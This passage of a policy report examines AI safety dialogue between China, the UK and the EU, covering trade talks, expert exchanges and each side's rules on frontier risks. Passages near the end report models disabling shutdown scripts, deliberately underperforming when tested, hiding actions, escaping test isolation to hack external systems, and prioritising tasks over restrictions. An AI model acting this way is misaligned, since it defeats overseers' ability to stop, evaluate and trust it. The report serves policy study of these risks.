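The export control group deals with issues closer to security. Wang Yiwei, a former Chinese diplomat who studies Europe at Renmin University, said in The Straits Times' *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions* that controls on semiconductors, precision equipment and AI would take several rounds of negotiation. He called the interests involved "highly zero-sum". Such talks affect who can obtain the chips needed to train a frontier model, but do not cover how to test the model afterwards.

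Šefčovič and Wang Wentao met again in Beijing on 8 and 9 October. They agreed to share more information about their export control policies and to warn each other before putting a company on a control list, according to The Brussels Times (2026). The warning is a confidence-building measure, and a similar notice could work for AI incidents, but the newspaper mentions no AI item. The ministers plan a video conference in January 2027 and a third meeting in March. This trade schedule is more regular than any the EU and China have had for digital policy.

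### AI in meetings below ministerial level

Safety came up more directly at a meeting with much less authority. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society groups, holds a regular round table with its Chinese counterpart. The 21st round table, in Hangzhou in September 2026, dealt with AI. *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (Wang, 2026), a report for a Chinese state website, described what the participants said.

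Luka Bogdan, from the committee's civil society group, argued that people must keep control of AI systems because the consequences of losing it would be unpredictable and very hard to manage. Miao Wei, a member of China's top political advisory body, wanted more research on AI safety risks and closer police cooperation against cross-border crimes involving AI. The round table thus covered loss of control and misuse, but only in general terms.

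Much of the rest concerned work and society. Lu Yi, director of a data centre at Tsinghua University, said that technological progress brings widespread benefits but harms particular groups, and called for stronger social insurance. Denis Jeambrun, a French trade unionist, suggested joint work on ageing populations, robotics and even chip production, on which the trade negotiators disagree sharply. None of the speakers could commit a government to anything, and the report mentions no plan to study any of these dangers together.

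The EU also funds the EU–China Think Tank Exchange Dialogue, a programme for European and Chinese think tanks. The EU's ambassador in Beijing, Jorge Toledo, highlighted the programme when he opened a conference on 12 May 2026, according to The Brussels Times. The conference covered half a dozen subjects, including "digital governance", according to a summary by the EU Delegation to China (2026) that does not mention AI. It is unconfirmed whether the think tank exchange has dealt with AI safety. Specialists have discussed AI safety in other unofficial meetings, including some on security.

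In July, Yu Xiaohui, the president of the Chinese testing body CAICT, lectured on AI in Brussels to more than 150 people, including Commission and Parliament officials. He discussed how China develops and governs AI and answered questions, according to the host, the Mission of China to the EU (2026). Although the lecture was public, it brought Commission staff together with the head of an organisation they would need for any comparison of tests.

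### What member states have done

France went furthest and earliest, issuing a joint declaration with China on AI and global governance during Xi's visit in May 2024. In *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), an interview with the Stockholm institute ISDP, Tom Abram, a researcher at the Foundation for Strategic Research in Paris, named labour as one of the declaration's important topics. The declaration came a year before the UK held its first dialogue with China on AI.

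China took part in the AI summit that France hosted in February 2025. It was one of about 60 parties that signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the United States refused to sign, according to Shine's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit*. The statement lists safety as one of many aims, alongside wider access, jobs and sustainability.

French policy has since moved closer to frontier safety. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. France would therefore have more to discuss with Chinese evaluators now than in 2024. It is unconfirmed whether the two governments have followed their declaration with regular talks.

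Germany's contacts with China have been about industry. On his first visit to China as chancellor, in February 2026, Friedrich Merz proposed resuming the joint government consultations last held in 2023, according to Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Merz wirbt in China für Regierungskonsultationen*. Those consultations could in principle cover AI safety. But Li Qiang presented AI to Merz as a new field for partnership alongside biopharmaceuticals, according to Eleftheros Typos' *Επίσκεψη Μερτς στην Κίνα*, citing Chinese state media.

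President Frank-Walter Steinmeier's state visit in October had a similar emphasis. *German president's China visit spotlights growing tech innovation opportunities* (Yin and Chu, 2026) describes AI and intelligent vehicles as business opportunities. Germany has joined Britain in a statement on advanced AI safety, but no comparable text with China is public.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi visited EU members Denmark, Sweden and Finland, as well as non-member Norway, in early July 2026. All four countries agreed to strengthen dialogue with China on global AI governance and to "explore rules on collective governance", according to Xinhua's *China, Nordic countries agree to strengthen dialogue on global AI governance* (2026). The wording comes from a Chinese spokesperson and relies on standard Chinese diplomatic phrases, so it may overstate what the Nordic ministers intended. It also does not specify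 who would meet or when.

Beijing has reason to favour these separate conversations, as Wang Yiwei expected it to work more closely with Germany and France and use differences within the EU, rather than treat the bloc as a single actor. At a meeting in Brussels on 1 December, however, Hungary's technology minister urged the EU to speak with one voice and start work on an international AI agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

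### Which powers lie with Brussels and which with the capitals?

A Chinese negotiator who wants a commitment from Europe has to know whom to ask, and the answer changes with the subject.

| Subject | Who can make commitments |
| --- | --- |
| Tariffs and trade rules | The EU alone, with the Commission negotiating |
| Supervision of companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | The Commission, within the limits of the AI Act |
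| Export licences for dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) | National authorities, under common EU rules |
| Military AI, intelligence and national security | Each member state |
| The work of a national AI institute | The member state that runs it |

EU law also bars member states from signing agreements that would affect common EU rules. France, for example, could not promise a Chinese developer lighter supervision under the AI Act, but it could let its AI institute compare test methods with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Commission officials can explain how the AI Office evaluates a model, but they cannot offer what a national intelligence service knows about Chinese hacking groups. A useful exchange on AI-enabled cyberattacks would probably need both the Commission and member states.

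The same division affected the October trade talks. The EU could not grant the dual-use licences that Chinese buyers wanted by itself, so it said it would keep working with member state authorities to facilitate some of them.

### Should Europe cooperate with China on AI?

For Abram, the question is where and how to cooperate with China, and he thinks Europe should try on AI governance as well as climate change. He argues that the EU and China have both done more than most to regulate AI, and that Beijing has shown interest in the AI Act. Harms such as AI-enabled cyberattacks also cross borders, so neither side can deal with them alone.

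Abram's most detailed suggestions are about regulation. China moved early to require labels on AI-generated content, and its Cyberspace Administration keeps registers of algorithms and models that could shape public opinion. Abram thinks European policymakers could learn from both without copying them. This is sensible, but Europeans can study published Chinese rules without Beijing's help, so it is a weak argument for a dialogue compared with the cross-border harms.

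Abram acknowledges several obstacles. Many Europeans associate Chinese AI with surveillance and prefer to work with countries such as Japan and Canada. Some officials suspect that both China and the United States want global rules that would keep Europe from becoming an AI power. European governments also disagree among themselves about how much to regulate. He also sees an underlying difference in purpose, since European law mainly protects citizens from abuse by the state, while Chinese law empowers the state to protect society and the political order from others.

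Gómez-Hernández and García García start from a similar list but are more pessimistic. They see three divergences between the EU and China, even though the official language looks compatible, with the EU calling for "human-centric" AI and China for a "people-centred" approach. First, AI strengthens a Chinese system of social control that the EU regards as a threat to human rights. Second, China exports that model by selling surveillance and "smart city" systems to other governments. Third, Chinese companies are outcompeting European ones, which pushes the EU to loosen the rules that gave it influence abroad. The paper cites the Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay some duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027.

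As a result, they argue, the rivalry has moved from bilateral disagreements to a contest over forums and coalitions, with each side trying to make its own rules the global norm. If technology splits into blocs, they expect Europe to stay on the American side.

Events in 2026 have mostly confirmed them. That summer China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body for AI governance and development. In October the news site Rapporteur reported that Beijing had offered the Commission a place in it. Interfax's *В ЕК опровергли получение приглашения КНР вступить во Всемирную организацию по ИИ* reported that a Commission spokesman denied receiving any official invitation and said the EU already worked with like-minded partners in forums such as the G7. The denial does not rule out an informal approach, and Rapporteur's sources said the Commission had told national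 experts about one that week.

No EU country was among the 28 that had joined WAICO by then, according to Philenews' *Κίνα προς ΕΕ*, a Cypriot summary of Rapporteur's story. The Commission had meanwhile signed the whole EU up to Pax Silica, a US-led group on the AI supply chain, and Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were among the countries that also signed individually. Philenews adds that Washington was preparing in August to warn members against belonging to both groups. Joining WAICO would therefore risk a dispute with Washington, while a quiet exchange on test methods might not.

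The two views can be reconciled. Gómez-Hernández and García García explain why the EU and China are unlikely to build institutions together, but surveillance exports and market share do not prevent them from discussing whether a model can help design a pathogen. Abram, who has taken part in talks on military AI with Chinese participants, wants to begin with the "lowest common denominators", such as a shared understanding of risks, which rivals could reach. Charles Michel, Costa's predecessor, also called for "responsible collaboration" in June, according to CEIBS's *Europe and China Must Pivot from Tech Rivalry to "Constructive Engagement"* (2026), though this is a promotional text from a Shanghai business school with an interest in good relations.

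EU leaders have only begun to work out a common position on AI. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), they held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, where Costa stressed international cooperation on governance and said they would return to the subject in February 2027. The report mentions no overture to Beijing, which China's state news agency would have had good reason to include.

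## What have unofficial expert exchanges between China and Europe produced?

Experts have written far more about AI risk than officials have in their talks, and have described the dangers more precisely. Chinese and European specialists meet regularly on military AI and cybercrime, and leading scientists from both have signed joint texts on frontier models. Officials later used similar language in several cases, but no public record shows that they took it from the experts.

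### The Tsinghua–HD dialogues on military AI

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) run the main series of unofficial expert exchanges between China and Europe. CISS is a think tank that also does research for Chinese ministries, including the Foreign Ministry. HD is a conflict-mediation organisation based in Geneva.

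The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) proposed talks on the risks of military AI at a preliminary meeting in October 2023, according to CISS (2023). HD has also drafted a code of conduct for AI-enabled military systems, after a two-year consultation with Chinese, American and other experts.

Four dialogues followed in 2024 and 2025. The two hosts described them together in CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (April 2026). The date of the first is unconfirmed. The second took place online in May 2024, the third in Seoul that September and the fourth in Munich in February 2025. CISS called some of them "China-EU" dialogues but named no EU institution among the participants.

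CISS (2024) listed Peking University and the Chinese military's National Defense University among the Chinese participants in the second round. The Europeans came from Leiden, Amsterdam, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Swedish Defence Research Agency. More than 30 scholars attended the fourth round, including Nehal Bhuta, a professor of international law at Edinburgh, according to CISS's *The Fourth Round of the China-Europe Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

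The participants agreed on four groups of risk:

- Technical weaknesses: bias, opaque reasoning, and attacks that poison training data or deceive a system.
- Human factors: officers may trust a machine's recommendation too readily, or decide too fast because the machine does.
- Operational errors: a system may malfunction or misread a real situation, while deepfakes and disinformation raise tensions.
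- Strategic instability: AI may lower the threshold for using force and deepen mistrust between states.

They then worked through two scenarios. In the maritime scenario, a military decision-support system (software that analyses data and recommends actions) misidentifies a civilian vessel. Gaps or biases in its training data could cause the mistake, and an automated process could lead to a decision based on it before anyone noticed. The agencies and countries involved would have no standard way to communicate about the incident, so a software error could escalate into a confrontation.

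The land scenario placed AI-enabled weapons in a conflict zone. If one caused unintended harm, responsibility might lie with the algorithm, the operator or whoever oversaw the decision, and the participants wanted states to clarify which. They also distinguished risks that better design standards can reduce from those that need rules on how soldiers use the weapon. CISS (2024) reported that experts from both sides at the third round held that such weapons do not change the basic principles of the laws of war. They favoured stricter standards for identifying targets and a human role in each decision.

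CISS and HD call confidence-building measures a central focus of the dialogues, but their summary contains few details. The participants wanted to proceed in phases, giving priority to technical problems such as bias and unreliability, and to misunderstandings about each other's technology. They also wanted governments to exchange more information and alert each other promptly to incidents and serious vulnerabilities. The summary leaves out what would count as an incident, who would contact whom, and how quickly, all of which a government would have to settle before it could use such alerts.

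The participants also wanted armed forces to slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages, so that people have time to judge them. They recommended regular expert meetings with officials from defence, foreign policy and governance bodies as observers, which would turn the series into a Track 1.5 dialogue.

All this concerns military AI rather than the testing of frontier models. A ship-recognition system can fail dangerously without being a general-purpose model, and its faults are weak evidence of whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen. The fourth round included a session on "AI Safety", where Xue Lan of Tsinghua spoke and experts discussed shared safety standards, but the summary contains no proposal for evaluating frontier models.

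The series focused more on frontier AI safety in 2026. According to CISS (2026), more than 20 experts at a fifth round in Munich on 10 February discussed how non-state actors might misuse advanced AI, how this risk differs between open and closed models, and how an incident-reporting system might work. In June the two hosts met in Geneva to prepare a China–Europe dialogue on "AI Safety and Governance", according to CISS (2026). It is unconfirmed whether that dialogue has taken place.

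The equivalent series with the United States is older and has progressed further. The day after the Munich meeting, CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, opened their fourteenth round in the same city. CISS (2026) reported that they worked on defining "loss of control" and ranking AI risks by severity.

### Peking University and RUSI on cybersecurity

In a smaller exchange between China and Britain, Peking University and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, held a dialogue on cybersecurity on 12 and 13 January 2026. They discussed ransomware, countermeasures and cross-border cybercrime, according to *UK–China Think Tank Dialogue on Cybersecurity 2026 Was Successfully Held* (2026), a notice from iGCU, a Peking University institute. Participants included academics from University College London and Beihang University, and staff from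 the law firm A&O Shearman and the data company RELX.

The notice doesn't mention AI or any agreed text. The two institutions had first met in person to discuss the subject in March 2025. News of the official UK–China Cyber Dialogue came a week after their second meeting, but no public information connects the dialogue to that meeting.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of meetings, solely about frontier AI, at which senior scientists sign a joint statement. The computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley founded it in 2023. The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* for the first four meetings, and on Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders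 sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) for the latest.

| Meeting | What the statement called for | Signatories included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | Yao and Zhang; Sana Khareghani, King's College London |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on developing AI that can replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks | Xue Lan; Zhang Peng, head of the developer Zhipu AI; Toby Ord, Oxford |
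| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency-preparedness agreements, safety guarantees from developers, research on verification | Xue; Mary Robinson, former President of Ireland; Sebastian Hallensleben, chair of a European AI standards committee |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems that are safe by design | Yao; Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Cambridge |
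| London, April 2026 | Coordinated prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao and Zhang |

The statements have become more specific over time. The first warned in general terms that future systems might escape human control, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In Venice, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists proposed that developers be required to show their own national authorities that a system would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing, and that countries could make market access depend on compliance with global standards.

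The London meeting took place at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories predicted that within a year, groups with little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can carry out now. They expected biological misuse to follow soon after. Their priorities were to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and build the capacity to evaluate those models.

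IDAIS is a global series, and continental Europe plays a small part in it. Most of the Western scientists who lead it work in North America, and most of the European signatories are British.

### The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report

Two larger documents involve the institutions that would have to carry out any joint testing. Singapore's government convened more than 100 experts from 11 countries in April 2025 to agree on priorities for safety research, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by the meeting's organisers. A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July with contributors from 13 countries.

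The contributors include Kat Lyness of AISI, Lisa Soder of the EU AI Office, two people from CAICT, several from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and staff of Alibaba, Huawei, OpenAI and Anthropic. Five of the 14 steering committee members came from Chinese institutions, among them Zhou Bowen, Yao and Xue. None of the 14 came from a British or EU institution, although one of the lead writers, Sören Mindermann, is at Cambridge.

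The contributors agreed on what needs research. On cyber misuse, they want harder tests of what models can do and shared reporting of serious incidents. On biology, they want studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker. They would test open-weight models before release by retraining them for harm, and develop evaluations that still work when a model recognises it is being tested. They regard much of this as an "area of mutual interest", and compare it to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information while competing for sales.

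The Consensus (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", and notes that contributors express their own views rather than those of their institutions. Lyness's participation therefore does not commit AISI to share anything with CAICT, but it does show that staff of the British, European and Chinese bodies can work on one text about evaluation.

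Governments have a larger role in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how to manage them. The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the series. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the latest edition, published in February 2026, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The more than 100 experts who contributed fully controlled the content, so a government's backing doesn't mean it accepts every finding.

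China, the UK and the EU all backed the 2026 edition, but the United States did not, according to *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026) in the newsletter Equitable Futures. British, European and Chinese officials can therefore use the report as a shared description of the evidence when they meet without the Americans. However, the report reviews research and does not commit governments to any action.

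### Have governments taken up the experts' proposals?

IDAIS's scientists presented the Beijing red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. They also presented the Shanghai statement to officials. Four later developments resemble what experts had proposed, though there are other explanations for each.

These exchanges most plausibly influenced Chinese tests for deception. In July 2025, Wei and Hu of CAICT signed the Shanghai statement, which called for mandatory evaluations because some models already undermine their makers' attempts to control them. Seven months later, CAICT added deception and loss of control to its benchmark. However, Chinese universities were already studying the problem, and AI Safety in China had described papers on it from Peking and Fudan before the Shanghai meeting. CAICT's benchmark is also not government policy.

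In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American AI safety institute. IDAIS scientists had been warning of this risk since 2023. But China's 2021 ethical norms already required human control of AI, two years before IDAIS existed, so the scientists can at most have reinforced the idea.

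That month, the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026) also warned that frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure, which the London scientists had made a priority three months earlier. By then, though, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown a jump in hacking ability, which gave both groups the same reason to worry.

The fourth case is an alert system for AI incidents. Both the CISS–HD participants and the Venice signatories had wanted incident reporting. In September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary said that Washington had proposed a notification system to Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. No source links that proposal to either group, and American officials could have thought of it on their own, since notification is a standard tool of arms control.

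None of these is a China–UK or China–EU text, though officials in those talks could be using a borrowed idea without anyone outside knowing.

### What speaks for and against these exchanges

The easiest benefit to verify is that the exchanges have kept going. CISS and HD held five rounds between 2024 and February 2026, while the EU–China digital dialogue apparently did not meet. A separate group of Chinese and European lawyers who study how international law applies in cyberspace held its fifth annual meeting in Suzhou in October 2025, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Sino-European Expert Working Group on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2025). Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) similarly describes five years of meetings with CISS that continued through a pandemic and two US administrations.

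Candour is harder to judge from outside because the meetings are private. Still, serving officers from China and Sweden seem unlikely to discuss openly how their own systems might mistake a fishing boat for a threat. Experts also do not have to worry about which powers belong to the EU, so a researcher from Stockholm and a lawyer from Edinburgh can discuss military AI in the same meeting.

The participants have no official mandate, so even a detailed plan for reporting incidents would need a ministry to adopt it.

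The same people also keep taking part in these exchanges. Six people signed all four IDAIS statements from 2023 to 2025, and only one of them, Yao, worked in China. Xue signed three, spoke at the CISS–HD dialogue and helped steer the Singapore Consensus. Li Qiang, a Chinese specialist in military law, took part in the preliminary CISS–HD meeting in 2023 and was in the CISS delegation in Geneva in 2026. Knowing each other helps participants speak frankly, but their agreement is weak evidence of what sceptics in either government would accept.

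Public output is the weakness the organisers could most easily fix. CISS posted the summary of the four dialogues on 18 June 2026, 16 months after the last of them. The summary contains no details of the "certain issues" on which Chinese and European participants differed. An official preparing real negotiations would probably find a list of those disagreements more useful than the list of shared risks.

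## Which AI risks do China, the UK and the EU all recognise?

China, the UK and the EU all recognise four dangers of frontier AI: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and models that deceive the people testing them. Only the EU has a law that makes developers test for these dangers. China's binding rules mostly concern the content a model produces, and its fullest official description of frontier risks is in non-binding guidance. The UK runs some of the most advanced tests in the world but has no law on frontier AI.

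Part of this agreement goes back to the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which all three signed. It expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentioned the problem of keeping AI aligned with human intent. The declaration did not require signatories to test for these risks, so testing duties come from each side's own rules.

### China: binding rules on content, guidance on frontier risks

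China's main binding text is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China must uphold "core socialist values" and keep their models from producing banned content, such as incitement to overthrow the state. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that developers who only publish a model's weights may not count as providing a service to the public, which would leave them outside the measures.

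Three Chinese national standards from April 2025 set out what providers should check. According to AI Safety in China, the basic standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and risks specific to particular fields. The standards are formally "recommended", but companies treat them as compulsory because they must submit keyword lists and evaluation data when they register a service.

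The 2024 technical document that preceded the basic standard gives an idea of the testing. A provider had to draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The document also mentioned deception, self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. Neither the draft national standard nor the final version includes these frontier risks, so a company can meet the standard without testing whether its model could help someone build a pathogen.

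TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has instead dealt with frontier risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework. It released the third version on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development through "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. It calls for vigilance in case humans lose control of the speed and direction of this process.

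The framework also describes incidents that have already happened. Some models disabled shutdown scripts to keep working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done. Models trying to raise their test scores have also escaped isolation and broken into real external systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and their evaluations harder to trust.

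None of this binds developers directly. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law, told state television that regulators can still use the framework as a yardstick when they supervise companies, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre said China urgently needed regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report.

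China is closest to binding rules on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued a policy that identifies "operational loss of control" as a risk. In it, they told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. China is also preparing a mandatory national standard for agent safety. If the standard includes tests for agents that bypass safeguards, China will have binding rules on one part of the loss-of-control problem.

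### The EU: a duty to test, with the details in a voluntary code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act defines systemic risk broadly, as large-scale harm from a model's advanced capabilities to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. Its binding articles don't list particular hazards, but a recital mentions weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret the law without creating duties.

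The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 fills in the details. Independent experts drafted it in a process that the AI Office ran. Signatories to its safety chapter must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers

For each risk, a signatory decides in advance what level it will accept, tests the model, and sends the AI Office a report before putting the model on the market. It must normally also bring in independent outside evaluators. A company that does not sign still has a legal duty to evaluate its models, and must show the Commission that it meets this duty in some other way.

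The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral but no large Chinese developer. Whether one has joined since is unconfirmed. But the Chinese company Zhipu AI was among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the May 2024 Seoul summit, which the UK co-hosted. The companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and to publish how they would stay below it.

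Chinese developers can fall under the Act without signing anything, because the Commission's guidelines treat uploading a model to a public repository as one way of placing it on the EU market. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk. A Chinese open-weight model could therefore come under EU safety rules while its status under China's own Interim Measures remained unclear.

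Whether the Act treats a Chinese model as posing systemic risk depends largely on a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. A common way to estimate a model's total is to multiply the number of parameters active at each step by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Newer Chinese models may well exceed it, but there is no confirmed public list of those that do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it.

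Enforcement is new, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has opened a case under these rules against any developer, Chinese or otherwise.

### The UK: extensive testing, no frontier AI law

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The report covers biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, autonomy, safeguards and political persuasion. AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times more likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus than those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Models' success rates in AISI's tests of self-replication skills rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, though AISI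 thought models would probably still fail to replicate themselves in the real world.

Developers take part in this testing voluntarily. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models, but had brought no such bill to Parliament by December 2025, a delay criticised in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough, according to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

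AISI's directors warned the prime minister about AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Their letter was dated 29 November, and the government published it the next day. They wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would suffice for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

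Their argument applies even if people still do some of the research. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do some of the checking. Mistakes that these systems miss could then carry over into the next generation of models. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported two further concerns from the letter: companies use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and each developer sets its own limit on acceptable risk, often with no way for outsiders to check that it keeps to that limit.

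The directors also cautioned that shortages of computing power or new training data could slow progress, and that much of their evidence came from developers' own estimates. AISI planned to publish draft voluntary industry standards within weeks, covering the monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research, and risk management.

Andy Burnham responded with four guardrails he wants the G20 countries to agree on during Britain's presidency in 2027: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. But *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) only asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with evaluation. The announcement includes a bill on the cybersecurity of essential services but none on frontier models.

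### The risks one by one

In the table, "Framework" means TC260's Framework 3.0 unless another version is given, and "Code" means the EU Code of Practice. The EU's duty to test applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

| Risk | China | EU | UK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Framework 2.0, apparently kept in 3.0; no duty to test | Code; providers must test | AISI tests; voluntary for developers |
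| Cyberattack | Framework; no specific duty to test models' attack skills | Code; providers must test | AISI tests; voluntary |
| Loss of control | Framework and 2026 agent policy; mandatory agent standard in draft | Code; providers must test | AISI tests and letter; voluntary |
| Deception of evaluators | Framework; CAICT benchmark, voluntary | Code; testers must guard against it | AISI research; voluntary |
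| Harmful content | Interim Measures and 2025 standards; providers must test | Mainly platform law; largest platforms must assess risks | Online Safety Act; services it covers must assess risks |
| Political content | Interim Measures and 2025 standards; providers must test | Code covers mass manipulation, not opinions | AISI studies persuasion; no duty |

**Biological and chemical weapons.** The 2025 version of TC260's framework warned that AI could spread the knowledge needed for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, the 2026 version still includes all the catastrophic risks that American lawmakers discuss. Chinese scholars share AISI's concern. Yao Xu and colleagues argued in *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a July 2026 report for Fudan University, that past biological attacks failed partly for lack of information, which AI could now supply.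 They cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers reversed the purpose of a drug-discovery system and got 40,000 potentially toxic molecules within hours. They added that biosecurity oversight still relies mostly on researchers regulating themselves.

**Cyberattack.** TC260 describes attackers who need only instruct an AI in ordinary language, and agents that start an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. AISI's measurements suggest that this risk is growing quickly. The length of cyber tasks that AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months in AISI's earlier tests, but in under five months by February 2026, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

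Here, though, each side also has the other's hackers in mind. According to Outlook India, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Britain set up its Cyber Dialogue with China after a series of hacking accusations. The safety documents mostly discuss criminals, other malicious users and runaway AI agents. They don't limit how a government's own intelligence service may use AI, which is probably what worries the other side most.

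China, the UK and the EU describe **loss of control** in very similar terms. The EU Code covers people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model, TC260 wants AI to remain under human control, and Burnham's first guardrail is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry also called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Onwurah's questions to the AI minister were about this incident, and TC260's description of models breaking into real systems to improve their scores may also refer to it.

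**Deception of evaluators.** This risk affects the tests for all the others, because a model that hides its skill at biology will look safe in a biology test. Under the Code, evaluators should reduce the chance of this. In an exercise that AISI published in December 2025, one team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and a second team could not reliably identify them. China recognised the problem in Framework 3.0, but Chinese developers can still choose whether to have their models tested for it. The Beijing company Fangcun AI recently assessed DeepSeek's version 4.1 independently and found cases where the model prioritised finishing a task over following restrictions, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*.

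**Harmful content.** China, the UK and the EU all ban some of the same material, including sexual images of children, and could compare ways to stop models from producing it. China requires providers of AI services to test for harmful content before launch. The EU and the UK regulate such content mainly through online platform laws, which also cover some chatbots.

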